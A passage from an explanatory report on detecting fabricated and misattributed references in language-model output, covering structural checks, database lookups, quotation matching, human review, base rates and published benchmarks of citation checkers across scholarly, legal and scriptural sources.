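3. Run each structural check on its own and keep "not checked" apart from "passed".
4. For each reference system and each model, work out the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, and give the counts behind them.

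The sample should come from raw model output because fabrications are rare in published text. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) ran a title search on 2.2 million references from AI and computer security papers. The search flagged 2,530, which sixteen assistants spent about a month checking by hand, and only 739 were invalid. A check of 400 references that had passed the search found no errors, but that result is consistent with an error rate of up to 0.95%, or about 21,000 missed references. The search could therefore have caught anywhere from 3% to 100% of the invalid references. *GHOSTCITE* also collected 331,809 references directly from 13 models, and half were invalid, so a small sample of raw output would contain plenty of fabrications.

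The wording of the prompts affects the result. For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, M. Z. Naser, an engineer at Clemson University, asked ten models for references in four academic fields. Naser labelled 74.1% of citations as hallucinated when the prompt asked for recent work and 55.0% when it asked for foundational work. In a control set, the prompts told the models not to cite anything, and none of the 3,030 answers contained citations. Naser concluded that models fabricate references only when asked for them, but the control set didn't test what models do when the prompt neither requests nor forbids citations.

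The sample also needs correct references, because a checker that flags everything has a perfect catch rate. Xu and colleagues asked the 13 models to judge 50 valid and 50 invalid references. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 rejected all 50 invalid ones, but also 44 of the valid ones. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested their checker on 100 confirmed fabrications and no genuine references. It caught 94 when partial matches counted as flags and 66 when they didn't. Leaving partial matches unflagged presumably reduces false alarms, but this test can't show by how much.

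Labelling by hand is slow, and automatic labels bring in their own errors. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian used a program to label citations as existing, unresolved or fabricated, then checked 100 of the labels by hand. They agreed with the program on 75. Given how often each side used each label, chance alone would produce agreement on about 33, so their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is

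(0.75 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.63

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program labelled 33 of the citations fabricated, and the researchers agreed on 29. A flawless checker scored against the program's labels would therefore seem to miss four fabrications.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as fabricated. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared programs that check scholarly references and found that the best one depended on whether a real work cited with wrong details counted as a hallucination. Recording two answers for each reference, as in step 2, lets readers apply either definition.

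### How precise the rates are

Suppose a check catches 30 of 100 fabricated references. Its catch rate on other references from the same source may well differ from 30%. A standard way to express the uncertainty is Wilson's 95% interval. With *p* for the observed share, *n* for the sample size and *z* = 1.96, it runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

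which here are about 22% and 40%. If many people repeated the study, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

| Result | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 fabrications caught | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 300 of 1,000 fabrications caught | 30% | 27% to 33% |
| First-page test on *Mata*, 6 of 9 caught | 67% | 35% to 88% |
| Page-range test on *Mata*, 0 of 9 caught | 0% | 0% to 30% |
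| 0 of 100 correct references flagged | 0% | 0% to 3.7% |

Reporting results by reference system and by model divides the sample into small groups. Five systems and four models make twenty groups, so testing 100 fabrications in each would require 2,000. Kim and colleagues calculate that with only 30 examples of an error type, two checkers may have to differ by about 36 percentage points before a study can reliably tell them apart.

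Measuring the false-alarm rate takes even larger samples. A check that flags none of 100 correct references could still have a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. At that rate, if the check caught 30% of fabrications in a body of papers where 0.4% of references are fabricated, only about 3% of its flags would be right. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,800 correct references without a single flag.

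The formula also assumes that the references are independent, but references in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. Zhao, Tang and Qian allowed for this by resampling whole questions instead of individual citations. Their interval for a rate of 38.1% from 720 citations was 33.5% to 42.6%. Wilson's formula would have given 34.6% to 41.7%, which is too narrow.

### Why planted errors can mislead

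Planting errors in correct references is less work than other ways of building a test set, because nobody has to look anything up. But the catch rate depends on which errors the builder chooses. Volume 924 of the Federal Reporter has fewer than 1,500 pages, so a range test will catch every page number changed to 5000 but none changed to another page within the volume. Models' inventions are more like the second kind. All nine in *Mata* had a page within the volume and a year that fitted it. Some benchmarks, including the one by Liu and colleagues, use implausible numbers.

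Kim and colleagues' benchmark shows how planted errors can differ from real fabrications in their dates. They planted most of its errors, including publication years five years in the future. One of its main test sets has 606 false references, 30 of them with a future date, so a test for future years would catch at least those 30, about 5%. The researchers also classified 72 fabrications found in published papers. None fell into the future-date category, and 40 were realistic references to works that don't exist. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which classified 100 fabrications from a 2025 AI conference by hand, likewise found that 66 were wholly invented.

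Planted errors can also be easier for a language model to spot. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to judge references from memory, and it caught 85% of the planted errors but only 66% of the references that a language model had written.

Other studies found no such gap. In *CiteAudit* (2026), the commercial checker GPTZero flagged 72.4% of 2,500 planted fakes and the same share of 467 real-world ones. The checker presented in *Source or It Didn't Happen* was right about 97.1% of a synthetic set and caught 97.1% of 957 fabrications from rejected conference papers. Both test sets used realistic errors, and both checkers look for evidence that the cited work exists. An invented title is missing from the databases no matter who invented it. Structural checks depend on the exact numbers in a reference, so these results give little reason to trust planted page or volume numbers as a test of those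 checks.

A planted error can also be very hard to catch. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) changed a pinpoint page from 364 to 371, and GPT-5 accepted the new page and wrote that it "explicitly says" something that isn't there. A check that page 371 falls within the cited case would also have missed the error.

Planted errors are still useful for testing the code. If a Bible checker accepts John 3:40, a verse that doesn't exist, it has a bug, and a developer can find that bug without querying a model.

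### Format and date tests on model output

The results of Zhao, Tang and Qian put a limit on what a date test can catch when a model knows which dates are allowed. Their five sets of instructions were:

- a plain request for five references
- the same request, limited to a range of publication years
- a literature survey with eight references
- a request that told the model not to claim access to its training documents
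- all three constraints together

The highest share of confirmed citations, 47.5%, came from Claude Sonnet writing a survey. Adding the range of years sharply reduced the confirmed share for every model, although the citations remained well formed throughout.

| Model | Confirmed, plain request | Confirmed, limited years | Labelled fabricated, limited years | Outside the allowed years | Most a date test could catch |
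|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 34.7% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 45.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 45.5% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 39.4% | 2.6% | 6.6% |

The last column gives an upper limit on the catch rate, calculated from the two columns before it. The calculation counts every citation outside the allowed years as fabricated and leaves out the fabrications that the program labelled "unresolved", so the real catch rates were probably lower.

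All the ranges ended in 2025 and half covered five years or less, so the models had to cite recent work, which was probably the least common in their training data. A model can copy an allowed year from the instructions, but not a paper's title and authors. Newer models may be able to cite more real papers, but matching the dates should be no harder for them.

Missing fields create another problem, because a citation without a DOI can't fail a DOI test. When the researchers told the models not to claim access to training documents, the models left out more DOIs, and the share of Llama's citations with a DOI fell by 11.4 percentage points. Each catch rate should therefore be reported with the share of references that the test could examine.

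### A classifier that uses only the text

Naser tried to detect fabricated references without any database or numbering table. A program measured 27 features of each of 69,557 citations, such as the number of authors, title length, year, whether the journal's name contained "International", and whether the citation had a DOI. Naser then trained a classifier to separate the citations that databases had confirmed from the rest.

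The best version reached an AUC of 0.876. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate as the flagging threshold changes. It equals the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen fabricated citation a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUC summarizes all possible thresholds, users can't infer from it how many false alarms to expect at any one of them.

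To test the classifier on unfamiliar models, Naser trained it on nine models and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each model in turn. The average AUC was 0.834. Individual results ranged from 0.916 for GPT-4o mini to 0.672 for Kimi K2.5, where the classifier ranked about one pair in three in the wrong order. Someone using it on a new model would not know in advance how well it would work.

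Most of these features are statistical signs unrelated to the rules of a numbering system. Only a few, such as a year in the future or a badly formed DOI, resemble structural checks. A citation of John 3:40 is always wrong, whereas a short author list is only somewhat more common among fabrications. For example, 5% of the citations labelled hallucinated contained "et al.", compared with 22% of the real ones. Flagging every citation without it would catch 95% of the hallucinated citations, but would also flag 78% of the real ones. A model that learned to list more authors would weaken this sign without fabricating fewer references.

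Naser's labels are a more serious weakness. Naser scored each citation out of 100 on its best database match and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. Of the 29,028 citations labelled hallucinated, 58% scored between 65 and 79. Naser had GPT-4.1 mini search the web for 75 of these, and it judged 71 of them real. If that sample is typical, most of the citations labelled hallucinated refer to real works, perhaps with some details wrong. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the hallucination rate for Haiku 4.5, the worst of the ten models, from 56.8% to 22.8%. Naser trained the classifier on labels from the threshold of 80, so its AUC partly measures how well the text predicts a close database match.

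Another possible flaw in the data is that the classifier could have learned to recognise some of the real citations by their format. In another set of prompts, the models chose papers from a list that Naser supplied, and the citations may have kept the list's format. The total probably includes these citations, because about 42% of all the citations counted as hallucinated, which is lower than the rate for either recent or foundational work.

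### Evidence on page numbers and other numbering rules

Individual cases show that a numbering rule can expose a fabricated reference. *Testing Our Foundations*, the audit of computing education research, drew on 113,588 references from papers published since 2021. One of the 30 fabrications it confirmed was "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", cited as pages 36 to 42 of a 2020 conference volume. No paper in that volume begins on page 36, and the researchers found no paper with that title. Xu and colleagues found a similar case in a computer security paper, which cited volume 54, page 862 of an engineering education journal for 2018. Neither number fits the journal's records for that year.

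These cases don't give a catch rate. The computing education researchers print in full five of the 30 references they counted as fabricated. Only two of the five include page numbers, and both fail the first-page test, but the researchers chose the five as illustrations. They also counted a reference as fabricated only if it contained details they could prove false. An impossible page number could be that proof, so even all 30 might make a page test look better than it is. In 17 of the 30, the title was real but at least some of the listed authors were false, and no numbering rule applies to authors.

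Most of the evidence concerns scholarly references, which often lack the numbers that structural checks need. No study appears to have measured what share of model-invented verses, statute sections, cases or patents break a structural rule. Research on statutes comes closest, but the Colombian study's estimate of about 3% depends on a model correctly identifying the bad citations. The Thai study identified invented sections by checking a full list, so all of them would fail a table test by definition.

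For case law, much of the data needed already exists. Liu and colleagues collected 8,000 citations from ChatGPT models and checked them against CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as fabricated if it led to no case or to a case with a different name. Applying the six tests used on *Varghese* to these citations would give the first catch rates by model, but the estimates would be rough. At GPT-5.1's fabrication rate of 6.57%, a thousand citations would contain about 66 fabrications, and a catch rate of 30% among them would have a confidence interval more than 20 percentage points wide.

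## Finding real references attached to the wrong names, words or claims

A chatbot's essay about the Qur'an quoted "There is no compulsion in religion" and cited verse 2:62. Surah 2 has 286 verses, so the reference passes a range check, and a lookup would find the verse. But the quoted words are in 2:256, and 2:62 is about the reward promised to Jews, Christians and others who believe in God and do good.

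Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, caught a quotation attached to the wrong verse by fetching the verse. They had GPT-4o and two Islamic chatbots, Ansari AI and Fanar, write essays on 50 topics, and used OpenAI's o3 to check the references. One quotation, "To you your religion, to me mine", was referenced to Quran 29:46. That verse is about how to argue with Jews and Christians, and the quoted words come from 109:6. The researchers scored each essay out of five and did not report how many references were wrong, so we can't tell from this example how common such errors are.

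Both references have valid numbers, so only a content match, a comparison with the source itself, can expose them.

### Wrong references to real verses

Abtahi, Shahid and Maksud (2026), in *Visual Sanad*, tested whether models notice misattributed verses. They took 100 Qur'an verses in English and paired each with its correct reference and three false ones:

- a nearby verse in the same surah
- a more distant verse in the same surah
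- a verse in another surah that shares some words with the quotation

People often share verses as pictures, so the researchers turned each pairing into six images with different designs. They then asked 12 models whether the quotation in each image belonged to the reference.

All 300 false references point to real verses, so a range check would pass every one. The table shows the share that each model accepted, for five of the models.

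| Model | Nearby verse | Distant verse | Another surah | All false references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.5% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 2.8% | 24.2% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.2% | 56.7% | 38.7% | 52.2% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

MiniCPM-V 4.5 labelled almost every image valid, whether the reference in it was right or wrong. Misreading the images can't explain this, because every model copied the displayed reference correctly at least 99.8% of the time.

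A heading such as "Verified Qur'anic Citation" in the image made InternVL3.5-38B more likely to accept references and Qwen3-VL-32B less likely to. Telling the models to ignore such headings and decorations did not make the weaker ones much better at distinguishing correct references from false ones. With that instruction, InternVL3.5-38B accepted 48% of false references instead of 82%, but it also rejected 43% of correct ones instead of 11%.

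GPT-5.5 accepted none of the 300 false pairings and rejected only one of the 600 images with a correct reference. If the false pairings were independent, its true rate of false acceptance could still be as high as 1.3%. It had probably memorised the Qur'an, one of the most widely copied texts in the world, and might do worse on an obscure statute.

A program with a stored copy of the text, which is about a megabyte for an English Qur'an, can fetch the cited verse and compare the words without a strong model. This should expose all 300 false references, because Abtahi and colleagues had excluded any verse that contained the quotation. They recommend that a system either fetch the verse from a trusted source or decline to judge.

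### Comparing the words

Translation makes the comparison harder. The essay that cited 2:62 continued its quotation with "The right course is clear from the wrong", and the two quoted sentences have 12 distinct words between them. The checking tool retrieved the right verse, 2:256, in Muhammad Asad's translation, which begins "There shall be no coercion in matters of faith". Only six of the 12 words appear in the part it returned, and five of those are common words such as "there" and "in". The wrong verse, 2:62, contains four of the 12 in the Sahih International translation, so a checker that only counted shared words would barely separate the two verses.

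Storing several translations helps. Sahih International's version of 2:256 contains at least ten of the 12 words. The checker can score a quotation *q* against a verse *v* as

*s*(*q*, *v*) = the largest value, over all stored translations *t*, of |*q* ∩ *t*(*v*)| / |*q*|

where *q* is the set of words in the quotation and *t*(*v*) is the set of words in that translation of the verse. It should leave out very common words, since a long verse contains most of them.

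Because scripture has a fixed set of verses, the checker can also score the quotation against every verse. If another verse scores much higher than the cited one, the checker can report that verse as the probable source. A reviewer who sees "closest match: 2:256" can correct the reference in seconds. Some passages repeat (Psalms 14 and 53 are nearly identical, and surah 55 repeats one verse 31 times), so the checker should accept any verse that ties for the best score.

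A paraphrase may not closely match any text, so a low score is a reason to read the source, but it is evidence of an error if the quotation is supposedly exact. One essay in the study by Mushtaq and colleagues had quotation marks around advice to pray when facing a difficult decision. The nearest source, a hadith in al-Bukhari's collection, instructs anyone planning to do something to offer a particular prayer first. The idea is similar but the wording differs, and o3 marked the quotation "partially confirmed".

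Quotations from statutes and court opinions usually need no translation, so the checker can require an exact match, using the version of a statute in force on the relevant date. It first has to allow for the ways in which writers mark their changes:

1. Take only the words inside quotation marks.
2. Split them at ellipses and square brackets, which show where the writer left out or changed something.
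3. Ignore capitals, punctuation, hyphens and line breaks.
4. Look for each piece in the source, in the same order.

A looser test would let serious errors through. In 1631 a London printer published a Bible that left "not" out of "Thou shalt not commit adultery". The other four words are correct, so a test that required 80% agreement would pass the verse.

A test that requires an exact match also flags human mistakes. Liu and colleagues found a brief, written before language models were widespread, that quoted "jurisdiction over all" where the opinion has "jurisdiction of all".

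### Five types of error in legal citations

Liu and colleagues sorted the false citations in real court filings into five types and built a test set of 1,300 excerpts based on them. The table gives an example of each type and how many of each the set contains.

| Type | Correct version | False version | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 133 S. Ct. 1017 | 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 | 158 |
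| Wrong case name | *Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338 | *Boone v. Vinson*, 15 F.3d 1338 | 189 |
| Wrong pinpoint | 830 F.3d at 514 | 830 F.3d at 511 | 177 |
| Misquotation | "falls within those carve-outs" | "resides within those exclusions" | 167 |
| Misrepresented content | Parole commissioners are open to suit when they act under a District of Columbia statute | They are open to suit when they act under the Eighth Amendment | 416 |

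Checking against a list of reporters exposes the non-existent citations. The other four types, 949 of the 1,107 errors, involve real cases. That proportion reflects how the researchers built the set, so it is weak evidence of the mix of errors in practice.

A thousand of the excerpts come from appellate briefs written before the spread of language models, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. To create a wrong case name, they replaced either the name or the volume and page with those of another real case. They made the same change throughout the brief so that no correct copy would reveal the error. Structural tests on court and year would miss a swapped name, but they might catch some of the citations with a swapped volume and page if the researchers left the original court and year in brackets.

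Each wrong pinpoint came from the pages between the start of the opinion and the correct page, so a test that the page falls within the case would pass every one. To create misquotations, a language model replaced a word or two with synonyms. It also rewrote what some cases had decided. A second expert reviewed 40 of these misrepresentations, and the two reviewers agreed on 95% of them.

The other 300 excerpts contain errors that language models made on their own. They come from an earlier study in which models were given the citation of a real case and asked to state its main holding. Liu and colleagues checked all 300 in Westlaw and found only 42 correct, even though they had favoured apparently correct answers when choosing the sample. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the result still shows that a model can badly misdescribe a case even when the citation is correct.

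The researchers had eight versions of ChatGPT write legal documents, and ChatGPT made some of these errors unprompted. For example, one document cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, but the case at that citation is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*. The table compares three of the versions.

| Version | Share of citations with no such case or the wrong name |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 25% |
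| GPT-4o, mid-2024 (the lowest rate) | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 6.57% |

These rates leave out wrong pinpoints, misquotations and misrepresented holdings, so the full error rates must be higher.

### What models catch with search tools

Liu and colleagues then tested whether models could find the errors. Each model could look up citations in CourtListener, open and search the opinions, and search the web. It kept a list of every citation, quotation and claim in the excerpt and marked each as correct, false or pending. The typical excerpt contained two citations. Models had up to 30 steps, and GPT-5 took 16.9 on average.

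GPT-5 did best of the five models in the first version of the study, from May 2026. Its recall, or catch rate, was 82.8%, compared with 63.1% without search tools. Fewer than half of its flags were right, a precision of 47.6%. The researchers combined the two in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 60.5%

About a quarter of the citations in the full set contain an error. A brief with GPT-5.1's error rate would contain far fewer errors, so an even larger share of GPT-5's flags would be false alarms.

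In June the researchers published a revised version with new results for GPT-5. They also added Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Opus 4.8.

| | GPT-5, May | GPT-5, June | Claude Code, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: non-existent citation | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Recall: wrong case name | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Recall: wrong pinpoint | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Recall: misquotation | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
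| Recall: misrepresented content | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Recall: all errors | 82.8% | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 47.6% | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 60.5% | 55.0% | 68.8% |

The May figures don't quite fit together, because GPT-5's recall on the five types works out at about 77% overall. The gap may arise because the scoring counted matching flags, so two flags on one error could count as two catches. GPT-5's June figures are consistent. Claude Code's percentages fit the numbers of errors in the May test set, so GPT-5's May column is the better comparison for it.

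Wrong pinpoints were the hardest errors to find, and no model in the May version caught more than 25.5% of them. Liu and colleagues attributed this to missing page numbers. Commercial publishers set the page breaks in printed reporters, and free copies of opinions often lack them. A model using such a copy can confirm that the opinion contains the quoted words, but not which page they are on.

In an example from the June version, a brief quoted two phrases from *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* and cited pages 608 and 609 of volume 130 of the Supreme Court Reporter. GPT-5 looked up page 608 and found nothing, because the case begins on page 599. It then found the opinion and both phrases, but the copy had no page numbers, so it left open whether the cited pages were correct. That was sensible, although a wrong page number would also go undetected this way.

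Missing page numbers probably explain only some of the wrong pinpoints that GPT-5 missed. In June, Liu and colleagues reported that 19.9% of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. If the cases with wrong pinpoints were typical, GPT-5 could have checked about four in five of them, but it caught only about half.

It also missed errors because it ran out of steps. In the May version, it reached the 30-step limit on 36.7% of excerpts, often after repeating a search that had already failed. Checking a brief with 1,000 citations this way could take thousands of steps.

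### Correct citations that the database lacks

The May test set also included 129 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. A model that treats "not found" as proof of fabrication will flag all of them.

| Model | Correct but missing citations flagged as false |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 43.4% |
| GPT-5 | 24.0% |

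Liu and colleagues found a lower rate, 10.9%, for Claude Code. Many of the missing citations were Westlaw or Lexis numbers, and Claude Code often searched for the opinion itself. Finding the opinion confirms that the case exists, but not that the number is correct.

GPT-5 sometimes overlooked that difference. One brief cited *Alamar Ranch v. County of Boise* by a Westlaw number. After several failed searches, GPT-5 searched for the wording of the claim and found the court's order on a government website. The case, date and content matched, and GPT-5 marked the citation as verified, although the order didn't contain the Westlaw number. The citation was correct, but a model could have attached another decision's number to this case, and this search would not have exposed the error.

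GPT-5 also accepted a citation when it found the same one in another court document. This is reasonable evidence for an old case, but false citations appear in court documents too, as *Varghese* does in the ruling that exposed it. A checker should look at how the other document uses the citation and give more weight to documents that predate language models.

Better public data would help with both missing cases and missing page numbers. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and a tribunal there described checking that a case exists as "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues argue that American courts can't expect people without lawyers to do the same, because commercial providers can charge up to $100 per query.

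### PubMed numbers on unrelated Wikipedia articles

Software can also attach a real reference to the wrong place. The Signpost reported in March 2026 that hundreds of Wikipedia articles cite unrelated papers with very low PubMed numbers. The article on the Arctic char, a fish, cites a 1975 paper on a sedative and sexual disorders. Each number leads to a real paper, and the footnote gives that paper's correct title.

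New Wikipedia editors who wanted to reuse footnote 1 typed "1" into the citation box, and the software inserted the paper with PubMed ID 1, which is about methanol poisoning. A reader's comment under the Signpost article quotes a note from Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing that dates the problem to 2018–2023.

The reference manager Zotero had a similar fault. In Zotero's *Will Add by identifier gobble up anything and output random new items?* (2017), a user describes pasting text into the program and getting unrelated papers, because Zotero had treated short numbers in the text as PubMed IDs.

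The software took each footnote's title and number from the same record, so comparing them would not expose the error. A checker has to compare the cited paper with the article that cites it. A language model can do this from the titles with little computation, as Claude did for the Signpost writer. Titles are enough to distinguish methanol poisoning from the League of Nations, but a paper on the right subject could still fail to support the sentence that cites it.

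Low numbers are suspicious. PubMed has about 40 million records, so the chance that a randomly picked paper has a number of 1,000 or less is about 1 in 40,000. The bug report suggested a related rule, that the editor should ask what users meant if they enter a number below 10 or below the number of footnotes in the article. Unlike an ordinary range check, this rule can flag a number that is valid but unlikely. It would catch this fault but not a model that attaches paper 23,456,789 to the wrong sentence.

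### Why someone has to read the claim

Many references support a claim without quoting anything. An essay by Fanar cited Qur'an 2:282 as evidence that men and women have equal standing as witnesses. The verse does concern witnesses, so its words overlap with the claim, but it deals with debts and specifies two women in place of one man. The reference also linked to the wrong verse, 65:2, which is about divorce. A program could have caught the bad link by comparing the two verse numbers, but o3 had to interpret the text of 2:282 to find the false claim.

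An exact quotation with a correct reference can still mislead. In the King James Bible, the first sentence of Psalm 14:1 reads "The fool hath said in his heart, There is no God." A reference that quotes only the last four words would pass every test described so far. Court opinions can be misquoted in the same way, because judges often quote an argument before rejecting it, and a dissenting opinion may appear under the same citation as the ruling it opposes.

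In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a lawyer's brief cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that someone suing for defamation must show exactly what the statement said and where it came from. *Blackwell* is a real case, and the brief gave its correct name and citation, but Liu and colleagues found nothing in the opinion about identifying the defamatory words. Someone had to read the opinion to confirm that the rule was missing, which takes longer than finding a rule that is there.

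Reading the cited source may not be enough either. One essay in the study by Mushtaq and colleagues described the animal sacrifice at Eid al-Adha as recommended but not obligatory. An Islamic reference site supports this as the majority view, so a reviewer who knew only the cited page would have accepted the claim. But scholars of the Hanafi school, one of the four main schools of Sunni law, consider the sacrifice obligatory, so o3 marked the claim as incomplete.

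## Combining structural checks with lookups and human review

Having a person read a source to judge whether it supports a claim is the slowest way to check a reference, so it makes sense to do this last, after a structural check, an existence lookup and a content match, in that order. Each step can reject a reference, pass it on, or mark it "not verified" if the result is inconclusive.

| Step | Rejects | Passes on | Marks "not verified" |
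|---|---|---|---|
| Structural check | A number the system can't contain, such as John 3:40 | A number in range with a date that fits | A system with no table, or a missing field |
| Existence lookup | A number that a complete list shows to be unassigned | A number with a record | A type of source the database lacks, or a failed query |
| Content match | A record with a different name, or a text without the quoted words | A matching name and quotation | A record with no text or no page numbers |
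| Human reading | A source that doesn't support the claim | A source that does | A source the reader can't obtain |

A rejected reference should go to a human reviewer, along with the reason it was rejected. Many rejected references will contain typing errors, and a search for the case name will often find the right number. An unverified reference should continue to the next step, because the court's own records may contain the parties' names even if no free database lists the Westlaw number.

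Different steps would catch the invented citations in *Mata*. *Varghese* fails at the lookup, while *Petersen* fails only when the program compares the case names. *Martinez* has only a Westlaw number, so it stays "not verified" until someone searches the Texas courts' records.

Calling a reference false takes more than a failed search. *Testing Our Foundations* required both provably invented details and repeated manual searches that found no such publication, and it did not count a reference that merely lacked its authors or venue. Topaz and colleagues used a looser rule in their audit of biomedical papers. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, they counted a suspect reference as fabricated if it was missing from four databases, and as a reference error if the work existed under another identifier.

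*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sequence for physics papers. A rule-based parser splits each reference into fields, and a language model takes over only if the parser fails. The program then searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and searches the web as a last resort. A second model scores the match from 0 to 10, and two fixed thresholds sort the scores into "exact", "minor hallucination" and "major hallucination". If a web address leads to a real paper with a different title, another model reviews the case.

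This system labelled 88.9% of its test references correctly, 5.7 percentage points more than the best general-purpose model. But it has no "not verified" label, and it counts any reference for which no similar publication can be found as a major hallucination, even a genuine thesis that is missing from every database. The test could not measure this kind of error because the researchers built it entirely from 982 works that they knew were retrievable.

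### How the base rate changes the meaning of a flag

Suppose 66 of 1,000 references are fabricated, close to the rate Liu and colleagues found in GPT-5.1's legal citations. Assume also that a structural check catches 30% of the fabrications and wrongly flags 1% of the other references. The last column of the table uses the same two rates for the check but lowers the fabrication rate to 1.23%, the lowest among the ChatGPT versions in that study.

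| | 6.6% fabricated | 1.23% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references in 1,000 | 66 | 12 |
| Fabricated references flagged | 20 | 4 |
| Correct references flagged | 9 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | 68% | 27% |
| Fabricated references that pass | 46 | 9 |
| Fabricated share of references that pass | 4.7% | 0.9% |

The check works equally well in both columns, but most of its flags in the last column are wrong because there are fewer fabrications. A pass is weak evidence that a reference is real, since it lowers the chance of fabrication only from 6.6% to 4.7%, or from 1.23% to 0.9% in the last column.

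At the higher base rate, 971 references go on to the lookup. CourtListener could not find about 10% of the citations in Liu and colleagues' older briefs, and six of the nine invented reporter citations in *Mata* led to no case. At these rates, the lookup would fail to find 92 correct references and 31 fabricated ones. A program that labelled all 123 as fabricated would be wrong about three-quarters of them. The other 15 fabricated references would match the number of a real case, and comparing the case names should expose nearly all of them.

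False alarms were also the hardest technical problem for Maxim Topaz. In 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview with a Chinese business newspaper, he says that with so many references, even a tiny error rate produces a very large number of warnings. His team checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabrications. A check that wrongly flagged one correct reference in a thousand would have added about 97,000 false alarms. The team used several layers of filtering, including a language model and independent human reviewers, and put the system's precision at 91%. If that figure applies to the 4,046, about 360 of them are false alarms, or fewer than four for every million references checked.

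### Five tools tested on the same references

Tools that anyone can download have much higher false-alarm rates. Badalova and Mayr ran five of them on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. Precision in the table is the number of faulty references caught divided by all flags. RefChecker caught 32 faulty references and wrongly flagged 36 others, so its precision is 32 / (32 + 36), or 47%.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Precision |
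|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

Flagging every reference would give a precision of 32%, because 33 of the 104 references were faulty. HalRef did no better, flagging 75% of the sound references and 73% of the faulty ones. It is designed for PDFs in the layout of one family of conferences, which may explain some of its errors. The other four tools are too close in precision to rank on a sample this small, especially as 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document.

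Nearly a third of the references in this sample were faulty, so the measured precision is higher than it would be in ordinary use. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39% of references on arXiv in August 2025 were fabricated. At that base rate, with the same catch and false-alarm rates, fewer than one in a hundred of the references Hallucinator flagged would be fabricated. Some of the others would have lesser faults, because Badalova and Mayr also counted wrong DOIs, mismatched authors and errors in publication status as faults.

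They attribute the tools' mistakes to poor PDF extraction, incomplete records and gaps in the databases. They advise having a person compare the DOI, title, authors and venue when a tool returns "not found" or "mismatch". They also warn against using general detectors of AI-written text for this job, because such detectors don't look up references.

### Real references that a database lacks

Bob Ambrogi's LawNext test of LawDroid's CiteCheck AI shows how a gap in a tool's coverage can make a genuine citation look fabricated. The tool correctly marked all the invented cases in the *Mata* filing invalid. In Ambrogi's own brief, it also rejected genuine cases that he had cited only by Westlaw number, giving the same "not found" message as for the citations he had made up.

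The message was accurate, because CourtListener did not have those numbers, but the label "invalid" was wrong. A structural check could have detected the Westlaw format and triggered a search by case name instead.

The tool does not check statutes, regulations or law review articles, so it could mark every case in a brief as valid while leaving the statutory citations untested. A numbering table may be the only automatic check available for those citations.

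A lookup can also return a case that a later court has overturned. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated a case. Citators come with paid research subscriptions, and Hicks reports that Free Law Project is still building a free one.

### Invented references that have entered databases

When Castel penalised the lawyers in *Mata*, he attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling. Westlaw and Lexis both added its full text to their databases and turned its citations into links, some of which led to other fake cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Within days the companies had replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. The opinion was part of the ruling, so this doesn't show that looking up 925 F.3d 1339 would have turned up a case called *Varghese*.

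Both services now print a warning above decisions that discuss unverified citations, and their policy is to leave those citations unlinked. But each has occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same volume and page, which could mislead a reader or program that treats a link as confirmation. By June 2026, only one other court had cited the fake *Varghese*, in a decision about a lawyer's misconduct.

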